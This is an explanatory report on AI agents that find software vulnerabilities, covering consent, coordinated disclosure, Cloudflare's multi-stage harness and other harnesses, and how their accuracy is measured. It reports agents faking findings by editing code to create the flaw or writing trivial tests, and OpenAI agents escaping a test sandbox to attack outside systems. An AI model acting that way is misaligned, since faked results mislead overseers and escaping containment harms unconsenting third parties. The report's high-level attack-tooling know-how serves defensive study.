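# AI agents that find software vulnerabilities, and their use against targets that have not agreed

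## What do vulnerability-discovery agents do, and what is permission to test?

Vulnerability-discovery agents are systems built on large language models that search software for security flaws and test whether the flaws they report are real. Some also write repairs. Software companies run them on their own products, and security researchers run them on the open-source code that much of the internet depends on. Attackers can run them on any system they can reach. The software may be much the same in all of these cases. Whether a test is welcome or an intrusion depends on whose system the agent touches and whether someone entitled to give permission has given it.

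### Flaws and the older tools for finding them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow, such as read other people's messages or crash a server remotely. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities; a button in the wrong colour, for example, gives nobody any power over the program. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a proof of vulnerability as an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. A file that makes the program crash may be enough. A full exploit is also a proof, so the evidence a maintainer would most like in a bug report can be exactly what an attacker needs.

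Programmers have long used automated tools to search for vulnerabilities. Fuzzing feeds a program enormous numbers of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. Static analysis examines the code without running it, typically by looking for patterns that have caused trouble before. Both produce long lists of candidates, many of them false alarms, so human experts still had to sort them, prove which were real and fix those. Team Atlanta, in *MLLA*, call traditional fuzzers "very sophisticated random number generators" because they generate inputs without any understanding of the program being tested. If a program accepts only well-formed files, it will reject nearly all random input, and the code that processes valid files will hardly ever run.

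### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes one prompt and returns one response, whereas an agent works in a loop. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, the agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out and reasons about the result before selecting the next. It keeps a memory of what it has already tried. It also has tools, which can include older methods such as fuzzers and static analysers.

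The harness is the ordinary software that runs the loop. A model by itself only produces text, so the harness runs the commands it writes, returns the output to it, and stores any findings. Many harnesses also include a validator, which tries to disprove each reported flaw before a person spends time on it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run at the AI company Anthropic. The agent reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to confirm or reject each suspicion, and finishes with either a bug report and a proof or a statement that it found nothing.

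Researchers use the word "agent" loosely, as Nie and colleagues complain. Lbath and colleagues define six levels, A0 to A5, by how much of the work remains with the human, an idea they borrow from the levels of driving automation. They call a system an agent from A3 upward. At A3 the system plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when the system gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target with no intervention, though someone may check the results afterwards. At A5 it also chooses its own targets, and this step matters most for consent. Up to A4, a person has picked the target and can be asked whether the owner agreed, but at A5 the person who started the agent may not know which systems it will test.

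Machines that find software flaws unaided are older than language models. In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, where, according to DARPA's *CGC*, seven machines spent nearly twelve hours finding and patching flaws in custom-written software on an isolated network. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, as the top scorer. In autumn 2024 Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep, a language-model agent it had developed with Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite. The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The Big Sleep team then failed to rediscover it in 150 processor-hours of fuzzing, though it still thought that a fuzzer written for the particular target would probably do at least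 as well as the agent. DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 with a win for Team Atlanta. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and the finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, by the corrected count in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Anthropic had used this general-purpose model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company held the model back from general release and gave access to eleven partners and some 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. By October Anthropic was offering its most capable models, with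 looser blocking of cyber work, to security professionals who qualify.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a free software library called Tally opens spreadsheet files. One volunteer maintains it, and hundreds of commercial products include it. Eight years ago, a contributor made a mistake in the code that nobody has noticed.

A researcher downloads Tally and sets an agent to work on it. The agent flags a suspicious passage of code, which is only a candidate until validation, the step that confirms or rejects it. The agent builds a malformed spreadsheet and opens it with Tally, which crashes as the agent predicted. The agent now has a proof of vulnerability. Security people would call the flaw a zero-day because neither the maintainer nor anyone else knew of it.

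Coordinated disclosure begins when the researcher writes privately to the maintainer. CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the process in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* as gathering information from finders, coordinating how it is shared with those who need it, and then making the flaw and its remedy public. CERT/CC avoids the older name, "responsible disclosure", because vendors think it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders think it irresponsible to be slow with the patch. The usual compromise is a deadline for publication. Lbath and colleagues report that finders commonly allow 90 days, but CERT/CC allows 45, and Carlini and colleagues commit to publishing no later than 90 plus 45 days after their report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026),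 a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, points out that waiting longer can also add risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime and a secret shared among many parties tends to leak.

Tally's maintainer now has to triage the report, judging whether it is right and how urgent it is, and then write, test and release a patch. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. Once the fix is ready, the flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, the standard public entry and number for a single disclosed vulnerability. Anyone whose product includes Tally can look up the number and see which versions are affected. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency, the vendor and the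 finder all aim to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions when they learn of the flaw.

Most copies of Tally are still vulnerable, because every company that ships the library has to adopt the new version and every customer then has to install it. Lbath and colleagues note that in large organisations, it may take half a year or more for nine in ten computers to get the fix for a client program. During that time the flaw is an "N-day", known but not yet widely patched. Operators learn that they must update from the public notice, which attackers can also use to find the flaw.

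Lbath and colleagues point out that the whole arrangement depends on the assumption that discovery is scarce, so a second person is unlikely to find a flaw before it is fixed. They cite one estimate that about 5.7% of privately held zero-days are rediscovered each year. Agents might undermine this assumption, because if a hundred people point similar models at Tally in the same month, several may well find the same flaw, and not all of them will report it to the maintainer. This is still more a worry than an observation. Lbath and colleagues find that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix and the time from disclosure to attack have not noticeably changed.

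If a thief had downloaded Tally instead of the researcher, the agent would have read the same code and built the same malformed spreadsheet. Only the next step would differ, because the thief would not write to the maintainer as the researcher does. This is why people in the field call these tools dual-use. Lbath and colleagues divide the work into four tasks: discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. They judge that patching mainly serves defenders and that the other three can serve either side. Validating a patch can help an attacker because someone who can tell that a fix is incomplete also knows that the flaw can still be exploited.

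Anthropic's experience suggests that it would be hard to train a model to patch well but exploit badly. Carlini and colleagues report that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits; the ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching. They expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though attackers could have the advantage in the short term. They compare the new tools to fuzzers, which attackers used at first but which now help protect a great deal of open-source software. The comparison is reasonable, but it is only one precedent, and it comes from a company that sells the new tools.

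### Copies and live systems

Before writing to the maintainer, the researcher tested Tally only on their own computer, so the crashes affected a private copy and no one else lost any data. Testing a live service can harm other people. An agent that sends malformed input to a working hospital booking system may bring down the system that patients are using, or retrieve their records as proof of the vulnerability. The agent may use the same technique in both cases, but here the hospital owns the machine and bears the consequences.

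CERT/CC makes a related distinction between flaws in a product and flaws in one running instance, such as a badly configured router or a hole in a particular website. A product flaw exists in every copy, so a finder can study it on their own equipment, and the fix has to reach every user. With an instance flaw, there is often no copy to study, so the finder has to examine the operator's own system. The operator can usually fix the flaw on the spot. Many everyday products have parts of both kinds. For example, a phone's owner can take apart their copy of a banking app, but the server it logs into belongs to the bank.

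However, a copy may come with its own terms. Carlini and colleagues worked on closed-source programs offline, but they also followed the rules of the relevant vendors' reward programmes. A test on a copy also stays private only if the agent cannot get out of the test environment. Anthropic's team ran each program inside a container cut off from the internet and other systems. Such isolation can fail. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

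### Who has agreed to what

Authorisation is permission to test, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the set of systems and actions it covers. The owner of an online shop can authorise an attack on the shop but not on the company whose servers it rents, even if the two look like a single target from outside.

Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses. NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines the team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", so doing the same thing without authorisation is just an attack. A red team normally works for one client under an agreement with that client. An organisation can also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the terms on which anyone may test its systems and report what they find. If it also offers to pay for reports, it is running a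 bug bounty.

CISA and its partner agencies advise organisations to make the scope of such policies as wide as possible, since real attackers ignore boundaries. But they want testers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm that it exists, and they list acts that a policy may forbid, including copying or deleting data, denial-of-service attacks and repeatedly accessing the system. A ban on repeated access is hard to reconcile with how agents work, which is to try something, look at the result and try again. Behaviour that is normal when testing a copy of Tally could, if the policy is read literally, breach a live service's rules within minutes.

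Testers also want some assurance that the organisation will not take legal action against them. A safe harbour is a promise not to do so if they follow the stated rules. In the agencies' sample wording, the supplier promises to treat good-faith research under the policy as authorised and not to pursue legal action against the researcher. If a third party sues, the supplier promises only to make the authorisation known. It cannot promise more, because a safe harbour binds only the organisation that offers it.

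An unwitting target is an organisation or person whose systems someone tests or attacks without their knowledge or agreement. Criminals use agents to attack such targets deliberately. A hired tester can also reach one by straying from the client's network into a supplier's, and an agent that gets out of a test can reach one that no person chose. An organisation that publishes a disclosure policy has agreed in advance to testing by strangers, but a tester who goes beyond the policy's terms does not have permission.

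## How is a vulnerability-discovery harness built?

The simplest harness runs one model in a loop on one program. Larger ones coordinate hundreds of agents for hours and put each suspected flaw through several checks. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of internet applications, has published one of the fullest descriptions of a harness. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains how the company's engineers built the system to search their own code, and gives counts of what entered and left the main stages.

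### Why one agent was not enough

The engineers first pointed a general coding agent at a repository (the store that holds one project's code) and asked it to find vulnerabilities. The agent found some but left nearly all of the code unexamined. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), a post from the month before, estimates that one session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a coding agent fills that window with source code while it pursues a single idea. When the window is full, the agent's software summarizes the earlier material to make room, and the summary may omit a flaw found in the first hour.

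Next, the engineers wrote about 450 lines of instructions for running a whole audit in one session. Some agents studied the code, others attacked it, and others tried to disprove what the attackers had found. This uncovered real flaws, but a single run found only about half of those that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. The context window still filled up after about an hour, and a dropped connection could destroy hours of work. An agent confined to one repository also could not see the other programs that used the repository's code, although many flaws arise where programs interact.

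The harness deals with full context windows and lost runs by keeping its memory outside the model. Each stage saves its results to a database as they arrive, so a crash loses only the task in progress. Each agent gets a narrow task and only the material it needs, which keeps it below a quarter of its context window, and it doesn't need to retain anything between tasks. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a similar research harness that keeps all its state on disk and uses ordinary program code, rather than an agent, to determine the order of the work. This makes the harness less flexible, but two runs on the same repository follow the same steps, so the researchers can compare them.

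Cloudflare took about six weeks to get from the first run of its instructions to a harness that covered 128 repositories in many programming languages.

### Reconnaissance and hunting

In the reconnaissance stage, agents read the repository and describe its architecture, including where outside input enters and where the trust boundaries lie, which are the points where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system. Every later agent receives this description. According to Cloudflare's May post, a model given a broad instruction to find vulnerabilities tends to wander without such context. The reconnaissance agents also decide which classes of flaw to look for. The harness has about ten built in, such as injection and memory corruption, and the agents can add others specific to the program.

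Hunting uses almost all of the computing budget. Each hunter looks for one class of flaw in one part of the code, and a large run has 50 to 200 workers active at once. Hunters can compile pieces of the program and run them in an isolated environment. Cloudflare credits this ability with the biggest jump in quality, because some memory errors are very hard to spot by reading the code. If a hunter notices something suspicious outside its task, it starts a sibling agent to investigate and continues its own work. About 9% of all tasks began this way, though the share ranged from almost none to a fifth depending on the model.

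The agents can also ask people for things they lack, such as a particular operating system on which to confirm a flaw. They had made 25,472 such requests by June, and in most cases the harness reruns the task after a person supplies the missing item. This would put some of the work at A3 on the autonomy scale proposed by Lbath and colleagues, where a person steps in when the system gets stuck. The engineers had also connected Semgrep, a widely used static analyser, expecting hunters to find it useful, but no hunter used it in a month of runs.

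### Validation

Hunters report many invalid findings if nothing stops them. Cloudflare's engineers saw agents alter the source code so that an exploit would work, then report the flaw they had created. Agents also wrote tests that proved something trivial, such as that a function for executing commands executes commands. Some exploits worked but assumed the attacker already had the access the exploit was meant to gain, such as permission to write to a database. A hunter therefore has to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses before it can file a finding.

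Ordinary code then checks that the files in the report exist and that the test and proposed patch are well formed. Next, in a step called adversarial validation, a separate agent with different instructions re-reads the code and tries to disprove the finding. Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026), a survey by the company behind the static analyser, describes this step as widely adopted. Harnesses that look only for crashes are a partial exception, as they tend to use the same model to discover a flaw and to exploit it. They probably don't need a separate model, because running the program again shows whether the crash is real.

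The validator in Cloudflare's harness cannot file its own findings. Cloudflare's engineers write in the May post that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words like "possibly". A validator that could add findings would be open to the same bias, and no one would independently check what it added. It can therefore contribute only by showing that the hunter's claim is wrong. The engineers found that two agents deliberately set to disagree did far better than one agent told to be careful, though they give no figures.

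Every confirmed finding must also be proved by a test that runs on the original code. An agent that can edit a program can create the flaw it is looking for, so a proof on a modified copy doesn't show that the flaw exists in the program people use. Anyone can rerun a test on the original code and see the same result. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof as false. The harness sets aside some plausible findings for a person to reproduce, but the rule probably still discards some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate.

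### Gaps, duplicates and other repositories

Cloudflare divides each repository into a grid, with areas of the code along one side and classes of flaw along the other. The gap-filling stage creates new hunting tasks for cells that have had little attention, because the engineers had noticed that models drift towards the kinds of flaw they have already had success with. A hunter that reports nothing may have examined code without flaws, or it may have stopped early because some component failed, so the harness marks every empty result as shallow and runs the task again.

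Hundreds of narrow tasks will report some flaws more than once. Software cannot reliably merge the reports by comparing their wording or the files they name, because one mistake can show up in several places and two different mistakes can be next to each other in the code. Reports are duplicates if they share a root cause, and Cloudflare found this hard enough to judge that it needed dedicated agents.

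For each confirmed flaw in shared code, a tracing agent follows the links between repositories to work out which programs that use the code would let an attacker's input reach the flaw. It then opens new hunting tasks in those programs' repositories. For example, the flaw in Tally, the imaginary spreadsheet library, endangers a web service that opens strangers' spreadsheets but hardly matters to a program that opens only files it wrote itself. The May post calls tracing the most important stage.

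The feedback stage uses rejected findings, shallow runs and repeated misses to rewrite tasks that are still waiting, so that later hunters do not repeat earlier hunters' mistakes. The reporting stage writes up the results for people to read. An agent did this in May, but by June a script did it without a model. The stages from gap-filling onwards run in a continuous loop, so even when a flaw turns up late in a run, the harness still validates it and searches other code for the same flaw.

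### A second model and a human reviewer

Findings that survive all this go into a second system, which removes duplicates again, judges each finding and prepares a fix. Cloudflare runs it on a different model from the one that did the hunting. Two agents that run on the same model share its training and may well make the same mistake, which a different model has a better chance of noticing. Cloudflare's description of the second model as an unbiased third party seems too strong, because developers train most large models on much of the same public code, and the company offers no comparison with a judge that shares the hunter's model. There is also a practical motive, since providers change their models without much notice and a harness that can swap one for another is less exposed.

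Unlike the validator, the judging agent decides whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the running system, using information about how Cloudflare deploys and configures its services. A real flaw can wait if nobody has deployed the code. The agent also checks that the flaw still exists in the latest version and identifies the team that owns the code.

A fixing agent then adapts the proposed patch and runs the test before and after applying it. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. Even then, the agent cannot merge the change until a person reviews it, because the test covers only the flaw and a patch can pass while breaking something else. In May, Cloudflare reported that a few model-written patches had fixed the original bug but quietly broken other code. Human approval also gives the company a record of who accepted each change, which its compliance rules require.

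In September 2026 Cloudflare began offering the harness to selected customers. *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* (Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues) describes a service that examines only code the customer has authorised. The service ranks the flaws it finds using live traffic data, so a flaw on a busy route under active attack goes to the top. Cloudflare's staff validate the output, and the customer decides whether to apply each patch. A customer may also let Cloudflare deploy temporary firewall rules that block requests to the vulnerable code.

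### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245 findings

The counts below cover the harness's whole life up to June 2026.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| Pool after another harness's findings joined | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | −5,442 |
| Removed as misdirected or low-risk | −1,154 |
| Left for the engineering teams | 7,245 |

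Cloudflare tunes its hunters to report too much, because an attacker can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. About 58% of the candidates survived validation. The other 8,742 include duplicates, plausible findings that still needed a person to reproduce them, and bugs that Cloudflare handled elsewhere, so not all of them were false alarms. The surviving share had risen from 35%, while the share that the validator rejected had fallen from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare credits better reconnaissance, but a more lenient validator would have moved both numbers the same way, and the funnel data alone are consistent with either explanation.

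The second system removes more findings as duplicates than at any other step, nearly two in five. Comparing every pair in a pool of 13,841 findings would take an agent about 96 million comparisons. Instead, ordinary code lists a few likely matches for each finding, based on features such as the files and functions involved. An agent then decides whether a single fix would close several of these findings. When a later run finds the same flaw again, the system reopens the old record.

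Cloudflare puts the overall reduction at roughly 65%, which matches a fall from 20,799 to 7,245. Some of the 7,245 came from the other harness, so the reduction in the discovery harness's own candidates was probably somewhat larger.

The remaining findings also vary in urgency. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository of about 30,000 lines of code, a single pass yields 100 initial findings and 80 distinct bugs, of which about ten are critical, severe or exploitable. The system takes about 14 hours to get from the first search to proposed patches for all 80. The ten urgent fixes then take five days to reach production and the others take 15 to 20, because people have to review the changes and release them gradually. Cloudflare says its findings come from an isolated experiment and do not represent unpatched flaws in its live services, but it also says its teams are still working through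 the fixes.

Cloudflare doesn't claim a miss rate, the share of real flaws in the code that the harness misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. The engineers know the harness misses some, because repeated runs keep finding new bugs. They also watch whether coverage of the grid is still growing, but a well-covered cell shows only that agents looked there. For the earlier, single-session version, comparing runs gives a rough lower bound on the miss rate. If one run found half of what several runs found together, it missed at least half of the real flaws, and more if the other runs overlooked some too.

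Comparing funnels between harnesses is even harder, because harnesses differ in what they count as a "finding". Semgrep points out that the term may mean a suspicious pattern that a model has reviewed, a candidate that has survived an adversarial check, or a reproducible crash.

### Filtering the code before the agents see it

Cloudflare handles large repositories by spreading them over many agents, while OpenAnt, an open-source harness from the security company Knostic, first reduces the amount of code to examine. Its first two stages use ordinary program analysis and no language model (Korda and Evron, 2026, *OpenAnt*). The analysis extracts every function and records which functions call which others. It then identifies the entry points, where outside input arrives, and keeps only the functions that this input can reach. OpenAnt packages each remaining function with the functions it depends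 on, so that a model can examine it without loading the rest of the repository.

A model then sorts the packages by exposure, and another model examines the exposed ones for flaws. In the adversarial stage, the model plays a remote attacker with no special access and must try several approaches before giving up. A valid attack must harm someone other than the attacker, which removes a class of pointless findings, as Cloudflare's threat-model requirement does. OpenAnt then builds a test for each remaining finding and runs it in an isolated container.

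Korda and Evron tried the system on eight open-source projects with 64,132 functions in total. Program analysis cut these to 2,281, and the exposure check cut them further to 586. The detection stage flagged 376, of which 190 remained after the simulated attacker stage, and automatic tests reproduced 144 of those. In OpenSSL, a mature cryptographic library with 15,232 functions, the system produced only one reproduced finding. For the 46 findings that were not reproduced, most tests ended inconclusively or in errors, so those findings may still be real. The trial cost $1,461, and Korda and Evron estimate it would have cost about $23,700 without the initial filtering.

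However, if the analysis overlooks an entry point, no model ever examines the functions behind it. OpenAnt is also designed to find flaws in which unchecked outside input reaches a dangerous operation, which largely excludes problems such as a missing limit on memory use or a departure from a protocol's specification. OpenAnt relies heavily on static analysis, but Cloudflare's hunters ignored it. This is probably because OpenAnt applies the analysis to all the code beforehand, whereas Cloudflare offered it as a tool that agents could choose to use.

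TitanCA, from Singapore Management University and Singapore's government technology agency, also puts the cheap steps first. It looks at each change as a developer submits it, rather than auditing a finished program. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe four layers:

- The matcher compares a function with a database of known vulnerable ones and uses a model to confirm any resemblance. It flags confirmed matches immediately.
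- The filter examines the functions that did not match. Its model has learned to give reasons that actually support its verdict, and it dismisses those it considers safe.
- The inspector holds a mock trial of what is left. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a third summarises the dispute and a fourth gives the verdict.
- The adapter learns from false alarms in one particular organisation. TitanCA omits it when monitoring open-source code.

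The researchers reached this order by trial and error. They first trained a single model to do everything, but it raised an unmanageable number of false alarms. They then ran the filter and the inspector side by side, which wasted money because the inspector made several model calls for each function, including those the filter could have dismissed. The mock trial is meant to counter confirmation bias, since nothing prompts a single model to challenge its first conclusion.

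TitanCA also aims at a different balance from Cloudflare's hunters. Precision, *P*, is the share of alarms that are right, and recall, *R*, is the share of real flaws that the system flags. Researchers often combine the two in a score,

F_β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

which treats them equally when β is 1. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.3, which favours precision heavily. A system with 90% precision and 50% recall then scores 0.84, and one with the figures reversed scores 0.52, although both score 0.64 under the usual F₁. Their argument is that developers who see too many false alarms stop reading them. Cloudflare can let its hunters over-report because it has later stages to clear up after them.

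By March 2026, TitanCA had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 previously unknown flaws, all of which developers had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 118 had CVE records. Confirmation and a fix from developers is a stricter standard than the one used for OpenAnt's 144 reproductions, which rest on tests that OpenAnt wrote itself. However, Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of TitanCA's reports developers rejected.

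### Procedures and harnesses that agents write

People wrote the audit procedure in each of these systems, and Cloudflare considers its written instructions the most valuable part of its harness. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write the procedure themselves. Its system, EvoHunt, keeps the model and a general-purpose harness fixed and changes only a "playbook", a set of text files on how to conduct an audit and what evidence to require.

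The playbook starts empty. An agent uses the current version to audit repositories that each contain a known flaw. An evaluator compares the results with the published advisory, which the auditing agent cannot see, and reports what went wrong. A third agent then revises the playbook. The old and new versions are tested on the same batch of cases, and the one that performs better becomes the basis for the next revision. The researchers used 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 to develop the playbook, then stopped revising it and tested it on 371 advisories from the first four months of 2026.

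With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the playbook raised the number of target flaws found from 6 to 23 out of 371. GPT-5.4 produced working exploits for all 23, compared with 4 of the 6 it found without the playbook. GLM-5.1, whose parameters anyone can download, went from 36 flaws to 42 and from 18 working exploits to 31. OpenAI's commercial scanner, Codex Security, found 34 of the target flaws and produced 13 working exploits. Only the playbook changed within each pair of runs, so both models' gains presumably came from the playbook's procedure.

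The two playbooks developed in opposite directions. GPT-5.4's playbook limits how many parts of a program the agent pursues and requires complete evidence, while GLM-5.1's includes repeated instructions to keep looking. When reviewers sampled findings that did not match a target, false alarms fell from 29% to none of 25 with GPT-5.4's playbook but stayed at about 45% with GLM-5.1's. In roughly 2 to 7% of cases, the agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with the evolved one.

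Because each test case has a known target, Wang and colleagues can calculate the share of targets missed, which Cloudflare cannot. Their best configuration missed nearly 89%. This is not a miss rate for all flaws, because a run that finds a different real vulnerability counts as a failure, and at least one such find matched an advisory that maintainers later confirmed. GPT-5.4 also judged every run, including its own, an arrangement that Cloudflare built its second system to avoid. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by requiring runnable evidence for the higher grades and checking the serious findings for consistency. They also evolved each playbook only once, so another attempt might have produced different results. Outside the benchmark, EvoHunt led to the discovery of 28 confirmed vulnerabilities in 18 open-source projects.

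*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu et al., 2026) describes AgentFlow, a system that represents a harness as a graph whose points are agents and whose connections carry information or trigger another attempt. AgentFlow can change the agents' roles, instructions and tools, which agents communicate, and how they coordinate. Earlier methods typically searched only a small part of the possible designs and used only the pass or fail result of each trial. AgentFlow also reads signals from the target program as it runs, uses them to work out which part of the harness caused a failure, and rewrites that part. Gianfree's reading notes on the paper (2026) add that before any model runs, a structural check that needs little compute discards malformed designs, such as one in which an agent waits for information that no other agent provides.

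Liu and colleagues report that AgentFlow with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.3% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks for agents. This was the highest score in the public leaderboard snapshot they used. They also ran AgentFlow on Google Chrome with Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model, and report that it found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. FreeBSD's copy of the Chrome release notes lists one of the two among Chrome's security fixes, also with a critical rating.

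*HarnessCompass* (2026) cites an evaluation in which automatic design methods often overfitted to the tasks used in the search and did poorly on separate ones. AgentFlow's discovery of ten unknown flaws in Chrome is good evidence that it did not merely learn a benchmark. It does not show how well a harness tuned on Chrome would work on another program, or how many of the ten flaws the same model would have found with a harness that people had designed.

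## How well do these harnesses work, and how much is due to the model?

Harness developers count success in different ways, so their totals are hard to compare. Lbath and colleagues, whose survey supplied the autonomy levels A0 to A5, rate claims of success on common scales and look for effects in a decade of public vulnerability records. Their evidence runs to early November 2026.

### Autonomy and correctness

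On the autonomy scale, a system at A0 contributes nothing to the task, one at A1 only gives advice, and one at A2 carries out specific steps that a person has set. Levels A3 to A5 describe agents. An A3 agent may still need a person's help, an A4 agent works unaided on a given target, and an A5 agent also chooses its targets.

Correctness is the share of a system's delivered results that hold up when the recipient, such as a maintainer or an independent reviewer, examines them. Most results fail that examination at C0, while at C1 most pass but each is still worth checking. At C2, results hold up as often as an expert's would, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 requires the same rate as C2, but on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. A system must reach at least C1 for its autonomy level to count, so an agent that runs unattended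 for a week and delivers mostly false alarms doesn't qualify for A4.

Lbath and colleagues score discovery, validation, patching and patch validation separately. They also group systems by who can use them: only the developer, selected partners, anyone who signs up, or, for open-weight models, anyone, since the parameters are free to download. The four tasks and four kinds of access form a 16-cell map. They grade the evidence for each result. E1 means that the only support is the developer's own claim, E2 that the developer gives details others can check, such as named targets or advisories, and E3 that an independent party has confirmed the result.

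### How AI agents scored the evidence

AI models did most of the reading. The collection held 53,057 sources, of which 9,859 reported a relevant result. A small local model ranked the recent ones about real software, and Claude agents then read in full the 1,100 most likely to affect the map. The agents had to support every value with a quotation, and a script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources. Those quotations were not invented, but they may not justify the scores the agents gave.

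Two agents scored each cell, one starting from the collected readings and the other doing a new search. They agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether a system had reached a level. A third agent then argued for higher scores and a fourth for lower ones. A verifier accepted 34 of their proposals and rejected 30, without knowing which side had made each one.

Two of the researchers also scored the 16 most recent cells themselves, and agreed with the autonomy level the agents had assigned in only ten. They then wrote down their scoring rules, had the agents rescore the whole map using them, and reviewed every step against its sources. This time they agreed with the agents on the highest level in 15 of the 16 cells. Some of that improvement comes from the change in method. The agents were now following the researchers' rules, and the researchers were checking existing answers, which makes agreement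 more likely than scoring from scratch. The two researchers gave the same rating on 88% of the steps they had both rated, so some of the disagreement comes from the scale.

The scoring agents were Claude models, and some of the most prominent results they scored were about Claude models. Human review is the main protection against any bias this introduced. For 25 steps, no source gave a correctness rate, so the researchers assigned a category by judgement. The final map has 128 steps, of which 85 rest on direct evidence from real software. It records when each capability was first shown, so it reflects the best published results and gives little indication of what an ordinary user would get.

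### What the map records

In 2024, models mostly performed single steps in pipelines that people had designed (A2). By October 2025, agents had completed all four tasks without intervention (A4). These are the main results for discovery and validation:

| Date | System | Share that held up | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | RepoAudit, a research agent | 94% of reported bugs | A3, C2 |
| June 2025 | XBOW, a commercial agent | 72% of 886 closed reports | A4, C1 |
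| August 2025 | A research system for Android apps | 97% of reported zero-days | A4, C2 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings | A4, C3 |
| May 2026 | Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | 96% of findings | A4, C2 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in a published harness | 94.5% of reports | A4, C2 |

Mythos Preview has the lowest rate of the systems rated C2 or C3, but it is in the highest category because it searched code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which system is best. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before submitting them, and if that result is excluded, A4 dates from August 2025.

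There is less evidence on repairs. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The best correctness figure comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners, where engineers rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. Engineers usually roll back a fix when it breaks something that people notice, so this figure would probably miss a patch that fails to fix the vulnerability. Agents at OpenAI reached A5 in July 2026 by attacking outside systems during a test.

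The 94.5% comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which compares 24 pairings of models and agent software. Each pairing ran in DeepSec, an open-source harness from Vercel Labs, on the same production codebase, which the researchers do not name. DeepSec screens the code for suspicious files, an agent investigates those, and the same model then re-examines its findings in a separate session. The main count, and so the 94.5%, includes only findings that the model confirmed in that session. Lbath and colleagues base the step to expert correctness for open-weight models on this study alone.

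### What precision leaves out

All of these figures measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, which anyone can calculate by checking the reports. They don't measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a system finds. Recall can't be calculated for real software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains, which is also why Cloudflare claims no miss rate. A system that reports one real flaw and misses all the others still has perfect precision.

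Galea Curmi and Wilde's data do set a ceiling on recall. Their 24 pairings found 265 distinct flaws between them, so the codebase contains at least that many. The best pairing found 60.4% of these over two runs, or about 160. Its recall over those two runs is therefore at most

160 / 265 ≈ 60%,

and lower if all 24 overlooked other flaws. Only one model found each of about 38 of the flaws. Repeating a run with the same model also changed the results. The findings common to both runs made up between 35% and 83% of everything the two runs found, depending on the model.

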